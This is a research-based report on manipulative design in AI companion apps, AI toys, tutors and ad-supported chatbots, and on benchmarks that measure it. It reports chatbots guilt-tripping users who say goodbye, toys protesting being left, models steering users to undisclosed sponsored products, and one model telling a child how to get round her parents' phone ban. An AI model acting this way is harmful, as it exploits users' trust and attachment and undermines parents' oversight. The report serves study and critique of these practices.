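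Flourish, by contrast, shows that a companion app can let users leave without appealing to them to stay. It focuses on wellness, operates as a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose) and sold no premium extras at the time. Any of these might explain why it made no such appeals, as might its underlying model or system prompt, but one app isn't enough to tell.

### Why adults kept talking

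De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults, aged 42 on average, chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion running on GPT-4. They then told participants to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example wording | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
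|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

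All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The widely quoted rise of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the last reply in the table. That number rose from 0.23 to 3.60, so the increase is more than 14 times the original figure and the new total is nearly 16 times as large. The ratio is so big because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

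That is a small effect for one conversation. It could add up if an app did the same thing every night, but nobody in the experiment used Jessie twice. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Outside the experiment, people might ignore the same message if they had somewhere to be, or stay longer than ten minutes if they didn't.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues tested statistically whether each feeling accounted for part of the effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer. Many angry participants seem to have written a quick complaint and left. Enjoyment did not help explain the effect, which counts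 against the defence that people stayed because they were having fun.

The evidence about participants' feelings is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported after the conversation. Someone who had just argued with a chatbot might wrongly remember being angry from the start.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After a chatbot pretended to grab one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, and one told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol".

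Guilt didn't explain any of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since people rarely feel they owe much to someone they met 15 minutes ago. The result is therefore weak evidence about young children, or about teenagers who have talked to the same companion every night for months.

A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared five-minute and 15-minute conversations and tested only the "one more thing" reply, which worked about equally well after both. Participants who received it were about 15 to 18 points more curious than the others on a 100-point scale, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. Both conversations were far too short to show the effects of a long attachment.

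Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. De Freitas (2026), in a later summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity had less influence on people who saw an intent to manipulate. Younger children would probably be less protected.

### What the appeals cost the company

A company might avoid these tactics if they drove users away. In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average rating was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you, remember?" and 74 after the arm-grabbing reply. People who read either of the last two replies were also more likely to say they would complain to others or that the company deserved to be sued.

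By contrast, people who read the "one more thing" reply were no more likely to want to quit, complain or see the company sued than those who read the neutral goodbye. They did rate it as more manipulative, so they noticed the manipulation to some extent but apparently didn't mind enough to leave. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, which differs slightly from what his own data suggest.

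These were reactions to a few lines of text rather than decisions by paying customers. Still, they suggest that market pressure would remove the crudest appeals and leave the most effective one. A company that tracked complaints would drop the arm-grabbing message but might never realise that the most effective one was also a problem.

All of these experiments involved adults, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a subject for future research. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 nationally representative participants, but the three final samples add up to 3,458, and the researchers describe only the last two as representative. They don't know whether the manipulative replies came from the developers' instructions, from training or from somewhere else.

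### What happens between goodbyes

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined the rest of the product in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which they selected as the most widely used apps of their kind in the Irish and British app stores. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription. At least two researchers then reviewed the recordings and noted each feature that met their definitions.

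They recorded 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphic design. Of the 171 anthropomorphic instances, Paradot had 58, Replika 51, Nomi 25, HiWaifu 19 and Linky 18. About a third of the 171 presented the character as having inner states, such as emotions or hunger, and about another quarter presented it as able to act in the physical world, such as by meeting the user for coffee. At least 67 were part of the interface, so companies could remove many of them without retraining a model.

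The characters declared a connection with the user very early on. To encourage people to return, Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a daily reward in virtual currency and assigned the relationship a level that rose with use. Higher levels unlocked new features, including greater "intimacy".

When the researcher said he was going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked why he wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's sounded a little hurt but walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression.

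These were single messages, so they can't show how often each app sends such appeals. The counts are also a poor way to rank the apps, since reviewers have more to count in an app with more screens. But unlike the farewell study, the audit covers users who want to leave for good. Rauh and colleagues cite research by Kirk and colleagues (2026) in which people found separation more distressing when the AI had been more relationship-seeking. The people who most need to leave such a product may find its appeals hardest to resist.

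### AI toys that object to being left

Toys extend the same design to much younger children. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four toys, one of which barely worked. The other three were Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen; Kumma, a teddy bear; and Grok, a plush toy from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. Companies market toys like these for ages 3 to 12.

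Miko and Grok sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", Miko put on a frightened expression, covered its face and rocked from side to side. Grok answered another goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?" When a researcher said she wanted to play with her friends, Miko started a nursery-rhyme video.

The video may have been a mistake. Miko also misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game, and Murray and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone designed the video to stop children leaving. Some of the other evidence is also weaker than it looks. Miko said it "would feel very sad" only after a researcher asked how it would feel if she left. At other times, all three toys said goodbye politely. Kumma told a researcher that it was fine to go and that it would be there whenever she wanted to talk.

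The testers didn't report how often each response occurred. They were also adults, so their findings show what a child might hear but not how a child would react. No published experiment seems to measure whether a toy's protest keeps children playing or how they feel afterwards about switching it off. The closest evidence is the experiment with the robot Robovie, in which most children aged 9 to 15 believed that a protesting robot had feelings.

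There are good reasons to be stricter with toys than with AI companions for adults. A four-year-old is less likely than an adult to recognise a plea to stay as a design choice, and Miko delivers it with a face and a voice. The plea may also come when a parent has called the child to dinner, so that obeying the parent seems to mean upsetting the toy.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, rated the overall risk of AI toys as "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) after testing Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. It concluded that such toys create emotional attachment by design. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Curio replied that it designs its products around parental permission and control. That is a reasonable answer to worries about privacy or bad language, but it is less convincing on attachment, because a parent who approves a toy can't know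 how it will later respond every time the child says goodbye.

The US PIRG Education Fund tested seven more toys in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous items. Their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A toy that persuades a child to keep talking may therefore become less safe.

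### Do companions make people less lonely?

The best argument for companion chatbots is that they comfort lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that adults felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, largely because they felt heard. A single conversation helped about as much as talking to another person. In a survey of student Replika users by Maples and colleagues (2024), about 3% said the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These self-reports can't prove that Replika was the cause, but it would be wrong to ignore them.

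Longer studies are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and these users also had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but they had lost nearly two-thirds of the participants. People whose friendships were already failing may also have turned to the chatbot more.

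In a 2025 study, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and found them concentrated among a small group of heavy users. In another 2025 study, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, both factors affected emotional dependence, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent.

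In the same trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The researchers didn't control how much anyone used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are uniquely addictive.

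In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group. The benefit was greater for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not vary with daily time spent. This is stronger evidence that AI use can cause loneliness than a survey would be. However, the study covered all kinds of AI, so some of the benefit may have come from participants asking colleagues for help instead of a chatbot.

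These findings can all be true, partly because the studies measure different periods. A chat can make someone feel better for an evening without helping her a year later. If the relief is reliable enough that she stops phoning her friends, the chats could eventually leave her lonelier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research that found this pattern, in which loneliness led people to AI companions and continued use deepened their disconnection from others.

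Relief and dependence can also occur together in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use, a pattern that averages across all users would not show.

The short-term relief is fairly well established in adults. Long-term harm is less certain, and it probably affects mostly people who use companions intensively or see fewer people because of them. None of these studies was designed to measure effects on children, and the French survey of teenagers can't show whether companions make them unhappy.

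### A companion for a lonely fourteen-year-old

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has changed schools and eaten lunch alone all week. At ten in the evening she tells her companion chatbot about it. It replies, "That sounds like a lonely week. Was there anyone you liked talking to?" She mentions Maya, a girl from her art class, and the chatbot helps her work out how she might ask to sit with Maya.

This reply isn't manipulative, because the chatbot doesn't claim feelings it lacks and its question helps her think about what to do. She might become attached to the chatbot, but that isn't the same as depending on it. A rule that forbade companion chatbots to comfort anyone under 18 would leave her with no one to talk to that evening unless she woke a parent.

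The same chatbot could respond, "I'll never leave you out like they do." This is also comforting, perhaps more so, but it encourages her to compare her classmates with something that can't get tired of her or prefer someone else's company. The reply makes lunch with Maya seem like an unnecessary risk.

A companion chatbot that stores a conversation with a user might ask her the next day how lunch went, or it might bring up her loneliness just as she says goodnight. Both messages would draw on the same conversation, so a rule about what a companion may remember would only partly solve the problem.

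The chatbot's reply might be most revealing a month later, when her new friend Maya invites her to the cinema. If it says "I'll miss you tonight" instead of "Have a good time", it gives her a small, groundless reason to feel guilty about having made a friend. If she starts turning down invitations so she can stay with the chatbot, or tries to use it less and can't, she has become dependent on it, even if its messages are gentle.

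Even without manipulation, comfort has limits. If a pupil were eating alone because other pupils were threatening her, she would need an adult who could do something about it. A chatbot that soothed her every evening might make the situation bearable for long enough that nobody found out.

### Role play in a language lesson

A Spanish tutor plays a waiter, and a thirteen-year-old has to order a meal and leave. When she asks for the bill, the waiter says, "¿Ya se va? ¡Pero si no ha probado el postre!" ("Leaving already? But you haven't tried the dessert!") This looks like a premature-exit appeal from the farewell study's list, with some fear of missing out.

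The exercise is still good, because refusing politely is a useful skill for a language learner, and she can't practise it on a waiter who never insists. The tutor's persona is also anthropomorphic, since the waiter may claim to be tired or to have a cousin in Seville. But the learner has agreed to the fiction, and the feelings he expresses about the dessert are part of the lesson.

The appeal becomes manipulative if it is aimed at the pupil instead of the customer she is playing. Suppose she types in English, "I have to stop now, it's dinner time," and the tutor, still playing the waiter, answers that he will be alone in his empty restaurant. She has left the role-play, and the tutor is using it to keep her from stopping.

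Young children may find it harder to tell when the game has stopped. A six-year-old might believe the waiter really is sad, even if she understood the rules at the start. With her, the tutor would do better to end the scene openly, perhaps by saying "That's the end of our restaurant game", and to leave out characters who get upset when she goes. The thirteen-year-old can cope with an insistent waiter, as long as the tutor stops playing him when she says it's dinner time.

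## Advertising, paid upgrades and the collection of personal information

A user who trusts a chatbot, or has grown attached to it, is also a promising customer. Shoppers generally know that a shop assistant who praises a coat is trying to sell it. A chatbot can recommend a coat in the same tone it just used to help with a history essay, so the user may not recognize the recommendation as a sales pitch.

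Selling isn't manipulative in itself. In open advertising, the user can tell somebody paid for the message and separate it from the help she asked for. An honest recommendation is one the chatbot would have made even if nobody stood to gain.

### Recommendations that favour the provider

Suppose a pupil asks a tutor for a good vocabulary app. The tutor can fairly suggest one from its own company if it says who makes it and the app suits her. It is steering her if it would have suggested the same app whatever she needed. DarkBench, the source of one of the earlier sycophancy figures, tests for this kind of steering, which it calls "brand bias".

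A company can make a chatbot steer customers towards sponsored products with very little effort. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help customers book flights. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid commission. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

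Models that recommended a sponsored product often didn't mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%, so a model that rarely steers people toward sponsored products may still do so without disclosing the sponsorship. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro recommended a sponsored service in 31% of trials even though it could have solved the user's problem itself.

The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results show how models respond to such instructions but not whether any company has used them. Users can defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work with twelve models and found that this short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and children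 probably won't suspect one.

### Upgrades and gifts

A price list in the settings menu and a notice that the free messages have run out are both open advertising. The same offer becomes manipulative when the company uses a person's distress to sell it. If a girl has just written that nobody at school likes her, the message "I want to stay with you tonight, unlock unlimited messages" suggests that she has to pay to avoid being alone. Joshi and colleagues knew of no example of such deliberate timing, but a message limit can have a similar effect without it, because it interrupts the people who are writing most, some of whom are writing because they are upset. A company could avoid this by letting such conversations finish before it mentions money.

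Gifts for an AI companion tie the purchase to the user's relationship with it. An app might sell a scarf for the companion's avatar as decoration, which is no worse than selling clothes for a doll. But if the companion says it is cold, or that a present would prove the user cares, the app is creating a worry and then charging to relieve it. Virtual currencies make these purchases harder to judge, since a child who pays 300 gems may not know the price in pounds. Proposed European rules would cover such currencies.

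Makers of children's apps used characters' emotions to encourage purchases before they had language models. Meyer and colleagues (2019) found advertising of some kind in 95% of 135 apps popular with young children. In *Doctor Kids*, a cartoon character cried if the player left the shop without buying anything.

### Questions that draw out personal details

An AI tutor has a good reason to ask which fractions a pupil finds hard, but not to ask what her parents earn. A question is fair if the answer will help the tutor teach her and the company won't use it for something she wouldn't expect. The second condition is easy to miss. For example, the company might use her answer to "What do you like doing at weekends?" to give her a better maths example, to choose an advertisement, or both.

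A chatbot can learn a lot about its users without asking them many questions. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' demographics, interests and personality from no more than half an hour of conversation about everyday tasks, such as planning meals and drafting cover letters.

People disclose more personal information to a chatbot that seems sympathetic. In a 2025 experiment with 502 people, Zhan and colleagues instructed chatbots to collect personal information in different ways. Offering empathy, sharing relatable stories and promising confidentiality worked best, and users saw little risk in it. Companion chatbots talk like this all the time, even when nobody has told them to collect anything, so the main concern is whether the company keeps the information and uses it to sell.

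According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Meta announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI to target advertisements on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta said it would exclude sensitive topics such as health and political views. A chatbot that shows no advertisements can therefore still provide the information used to target them elsewhere.

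### Which chatbots carry advertising

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began testing them in the United States. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear on the Free plan and the lower-priced Go plan, but not on more expensive plans or on school and university accounts. They are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

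OpenAI states that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers, because a separate system selects the advertisements and the chatbot can't see them unless the user shares one with it. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the design makes it plausible. The current conversation does help determine which advertisement appears, as do past chats and memories if the user has switched on personalisation and those features.

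OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies these accounts by the age in the account and by a model that estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult will see advertisements. A child who isn't logged in may also see them, since OpenAI shows advertisements to logged-out users, though it says these are suitable for all audiences. It keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

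Users on OpenAI's Free plan can turn advertisements off, but they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. When they reach the message limit, a banner may offer to turn advertisements back on. OpenAI discloses this trade-off, so it isn't deceptive, but the company repeats the offer just when the user wants to continue.

The rules for advertising in ChatGPT are recent and still changing. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to them between March and August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit that collected 3,602 advertisements using 91 simulated accounts. The audit suggests that some people see advertisements more often than others. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income associated with an account. If that rate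 held, an additional $20,000 would lower the odds by about a third (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). This doesn't show that anyone intended the difference.

Google shows advertisements in its AI search products. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* says that they can appear above, below or within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with the search engine, also shows them. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was extending AI Mode ads to ten more countries, promising to label them clearly, and introducing them after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reports that observers have since seen an ad as late as the fourth follow-up.

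Google's rule for minors is weaker than OpenAI's. Google's *Ad-serving protections for teens*, which covers its products generally, bans personalised advertising and restricts sensitive ad categories on under-18s' accounts, but does not ban all advertising.

Google may also put advertisements in its Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that Google was recruiting a director to build advertisements that draw on several messages in a chat. *ChatGPT Begins Testing Ads While Keeping Answers Independent and Conversations Private* notes that Anthropic opposed advertising in Claude when ChatGPT's test began. Such positions can change. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", and his company adopted it less than two years later.

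### Whether adults notice, and what they choose

None of these companies says it lets advertisers pay for the wording of an answer. Two experiments suggest why paid wording would be worse than an ad in a box below the answer.

Tang and colleagues had 179 American adults use a chatbot for writing and planning tasks. One group saw no advertisements. For the others, the chatbot worked products into its answers, either without a label or with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Most people in these groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of those shown the label said they hadn't noticed it. Only three or four people clicked on it, while more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop.

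Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers with no advertising. When the researchers revealed the advertising, many participants called it manipulative. An average conversation contained nearly eight product mentions, which is unusually frequent, so people might find rarer advertisements even harder to spot.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 books. Some used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

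| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

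The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias were given a zero, and most people scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, only 22% noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books.

Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade them. It then praised sponsored books, tailored its pitch to the reader and described the alternatives briefly or with caveats. Adding caveats about the other books was the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored one. The researchers didn't control when the models used each tactic, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices, but it suggests that looking only for exaggerated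 praise would miss much of the steering.

With labels, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors (5.7 ± 6.8 points) is compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers ran the labelled version as a separate study a few weeks later. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

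The stakes were low. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and in every group more than 60% did. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. Another explanation is that most participants cared little which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer. People may resist more when they are spending their own money on something they need.

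### Whether children recognise it

Both experiments excluded children. The nearest evidence concerns older kinds of advertising, and gives little reason to expect children to do better than adults. In 2015 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showed children a page of Google results on which the paid results were marked "Ad" in an orange box. Only 31% of 12- to 15-year-olds and 16% of 8- to 11-year-olds who used search engines identified the paid results as advertising. The labels have changed since, but the advertisements on that page were separate from the other results.

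In a conversation without that separation, a child has to work out for herself, while thinking about her homework, that a helpful sentence also benefits someone else. If she likes the chatbot, she has less reason to look for another motive.

Rules that cover only formal advertisements can also miss much of the promotion that users see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that minors' accounts saw fewer formal advertisements than adults' but still received heavily personalised, poorly disclosed promotion, much of it in the videos themselves. Such rules would similarly miss sponsored products that a chatbot recommended to children in its answers, even if it showed them no advertisements.

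### One homework question, three answers

Suppose a twelve-year-old asks a chatbot how to add 1/2 and 1/3, and an invented company called FractionFox sells a fractions app.

1. **No promotion.** The chatbot explains that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so she needs a size that fits into both. Sixths work. One half is 3/6, one third is 2/6, and together they make 5/6.
2. **A labelled advertisement.** She gets the same explanation. Below it, a separate box reads "Sponsored: FractionFox, an app for practising fractions".
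3. **A promotion woven in.** The chatbot writes, "Most people get stuck here because textbooks make it confusing. FractionFox turns both into sixths for you, so you just add 3/6 and 2/6 to get 5/6. With Plus you'll never have to worry about denominators again!"

A labelled advertisement in a children's homework tool may distract a child, and the tool would be better without it. But she can ignore the advertisement and still learn how to add fractions.

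The third answer gives the right total but doesn't explain why the pieces have to be sixths, which is the step she asked about, because the app does that part. She will need that step in a test, where she won't have the app. The promotion also gives the company a reason to keep the explanation incomplete, since a pupil who understands denominators needs Plus less.

The answer also leaves her less able to make an informed choice. She asked only about fractions, and she sees no price and no alternative except textbooks, which are presented unfavorably. The correct sum makes the rest of the answer seem trustworthy.

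A parent or teacher who checked only the sum would find nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues' chatbot solved 69.4% of 250 school maths problems correctly with advertisements and 70.3% without them. If the third answer were labelled "Sponsored", the girl would know that somebody had paid for it, but she still wouldn't know why she needed sixths.

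## How manipulative behaviour is detected and measured

Suppose a parent complains that an AI maths tutor told her daughter, "I'll be so sad if you leave me now." An investigator would need separate evidence to establish how often the tutor writes such things, whether they keep pupils working, and whether the company intended or rewarded them.

| What to find out | Usual methods | What the answer leaves open |
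|---|---|---|
| How often the product uses manipulative cues (propensity) | Benchmarks, test accounts, real conversations | Whether the cues influence anyone |
| Whether the cues change beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) | Randomised experiments, companies' own product trials | How often users meet the cues in ordinary use |
| Whether the provider intended or rewarded them | Internal documents, training records, tests that vary the system prompt | Whether anyone came to harm |

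### DarkBench and its successor

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. DarkBench was an early attempt to build one for dark patterns. Kran and colleagues wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. The six categories were sycophancy, brand bias, user retention (fostering a sense of friendship), anthropomorphism, "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it) and harmful generation. Fourteen models from five companies answered each prompt once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the answers.

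The judges found the pattern in 48% of answers on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common at 79%, followed by user retention at 77%.

The prompts were adversarial, so the figure shows how often a model behaves manipulatively when somebody tries to provoke it. It doesn't mean that half of a chatbot's ordinary replies are manipulative. Each test was a single message, so a companion chatbot that becomes clingy after an hour could pass. Kran and colleagues also could not test the private system prompts that companies use in their products.

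Harmful generation doesn't belong on the list. It covers a model's willingness to write misinformation or give criminal advice, which is a safety problem but doesn't steer the user against her own intentions. Leaving it out barely changes the overall average, which falls to 47%, but changes the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash does slightly better than GPT-4o when harmful generation is included (53% against 55%), but worse when it is left out (57% against 50%).

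*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, ten categories and nearly 40 models. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. Most of the drop from DarkBench's 48% may come from the change of test, because the same model, Llama 3 70B, scored 61% on DarkBench and 30% on the English version of DarkBench+. User retention, the category most relevant to children who won't log off, hardly fell and still appeared in 72% of Chinese answers and 75% of English ones.

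Claude Opus 4 did best, at about 18% in Chinese. Its published English average of 11.7% is hard to reconcile with its category scores, which average about 17%, but it would rank first with either figure.

DarkBench+ kept the single-message format and the harmful-generation category. It also excluded safety refusals from scoring, which can badly distort the results. A model that refused nine dangerous requests and complied with the tenth would score 100%, because only the tenth would count.

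### Conversations with a simulated user

Longer tests need a user to talk to the model, and researchers usually use another model to play that part. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played users with a dilemma, such as whether to buy an old smartwatch or a new one. Thirteen models each advised these users in 1,000 scenarios, over four turns. GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including false urgency, invented authority and emotional blackmail, so the worst possible total was 150.

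Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower than all four, which suggests that capable models are not necessarily manipulative.

The models tended to agree with the user and blur the issue early in the conversations, and to invent facts and authorities in the middle. Emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependency came mostly towards the end, so a single-message test would not detect them.

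The most common tactics were not the most effective. Yue and colleagues rated how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies but correlated only weakly with resistance (−0.33). Emotional blackmail was much rarer and had a correlation of −0.81. This evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-4o simulated the user and may have learned to give in to blackmail from characters in its training text.

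Each scenario also gave the tested model a private objective, so the scores don't show what models do unprompted. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation, its dependency score rose by 0.70 points and its emotional-blackmail score by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

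An investigator with a company's real system prompt could use the same method by running the product with and without a suspicious line, such as "keep the user engaged", and comparing its behaviour. This would show the line's effect, but not what its writer intended.

Other tests measure whether a model will manipulate on request. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. These results are relevant when a bad actor controls the chatbot, but a model that refuses such requests might still manipulate users without being asked to, for example by pleading with a child to keep chatting at bedtime.

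### Tests built around children

Several benchmarks now simulate conversations with children. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts and found failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. These overall rates are weak evidence of how much models manipulate young users, because eight of the twelve categories concern people who want to use AI against children, for instance to groom or impersonate them.

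The categories written from a child's point of view are more useful here. Claude Fable 5 failed 17% of the prompts on emotional dependency and 7% of those on anthropomorphism, while GPT-5.5 failed 44% and 56% respectively. In one failure, a child wrote that her parents had found out about her Replika friend and taken her phone away. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that her parents couldn't remove it from every device and suggested using a library computer or a school tablet. It added, "I'll be waiting every single time." These results are from June 2026, and companies have since released newer models.

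Three models judged the answers, with Claude Opus 4.6 given 70% of the weight. This raises a concern about bias, because another Claude model came first. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights that best matched human judgements, which makes a simple bias towards Claude models unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Agreement between the judges and parents, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Two parents who rated the same answers reached 0.52, agreeing 78% of the time. The judges were therefore only moderately reliable, about the same as a second parent. A single clinical psychologist, rather than parents, labelled the emotional-dependency answers.

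Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also scored an imaginary model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." The judges accepted 99.9% of its answers, which is good evidence that they weren't simply reacting to alarming prompts. But the result also means a chatbot could get a nearly perfect score by giving a lonely child no help at all. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts assess chatbots, criticises benchmarks in general for treating refusal as the main safeguard.

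Simulated children often write like adults, according to the same study. Language models also generated CAREBench's prompts, though the psychologist checked those in the clinical categories and rated 73% of them very realistic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) simulates children at different stages of development. It is still unclear how closely any of these simulations resembles a real child, who may misspell an important word, change the subject or leave mid-conversation.

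KORA, a child-safety project, tests AI models in conversations of several turns with simulated children. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, which covered 25 kinds of risk. apgard, which adapted the method to young people's mental wellbeing, never uses a model to judge its own responses. The judge may still come from the same company as the model being tested, and scores from different judges are harder to compare.

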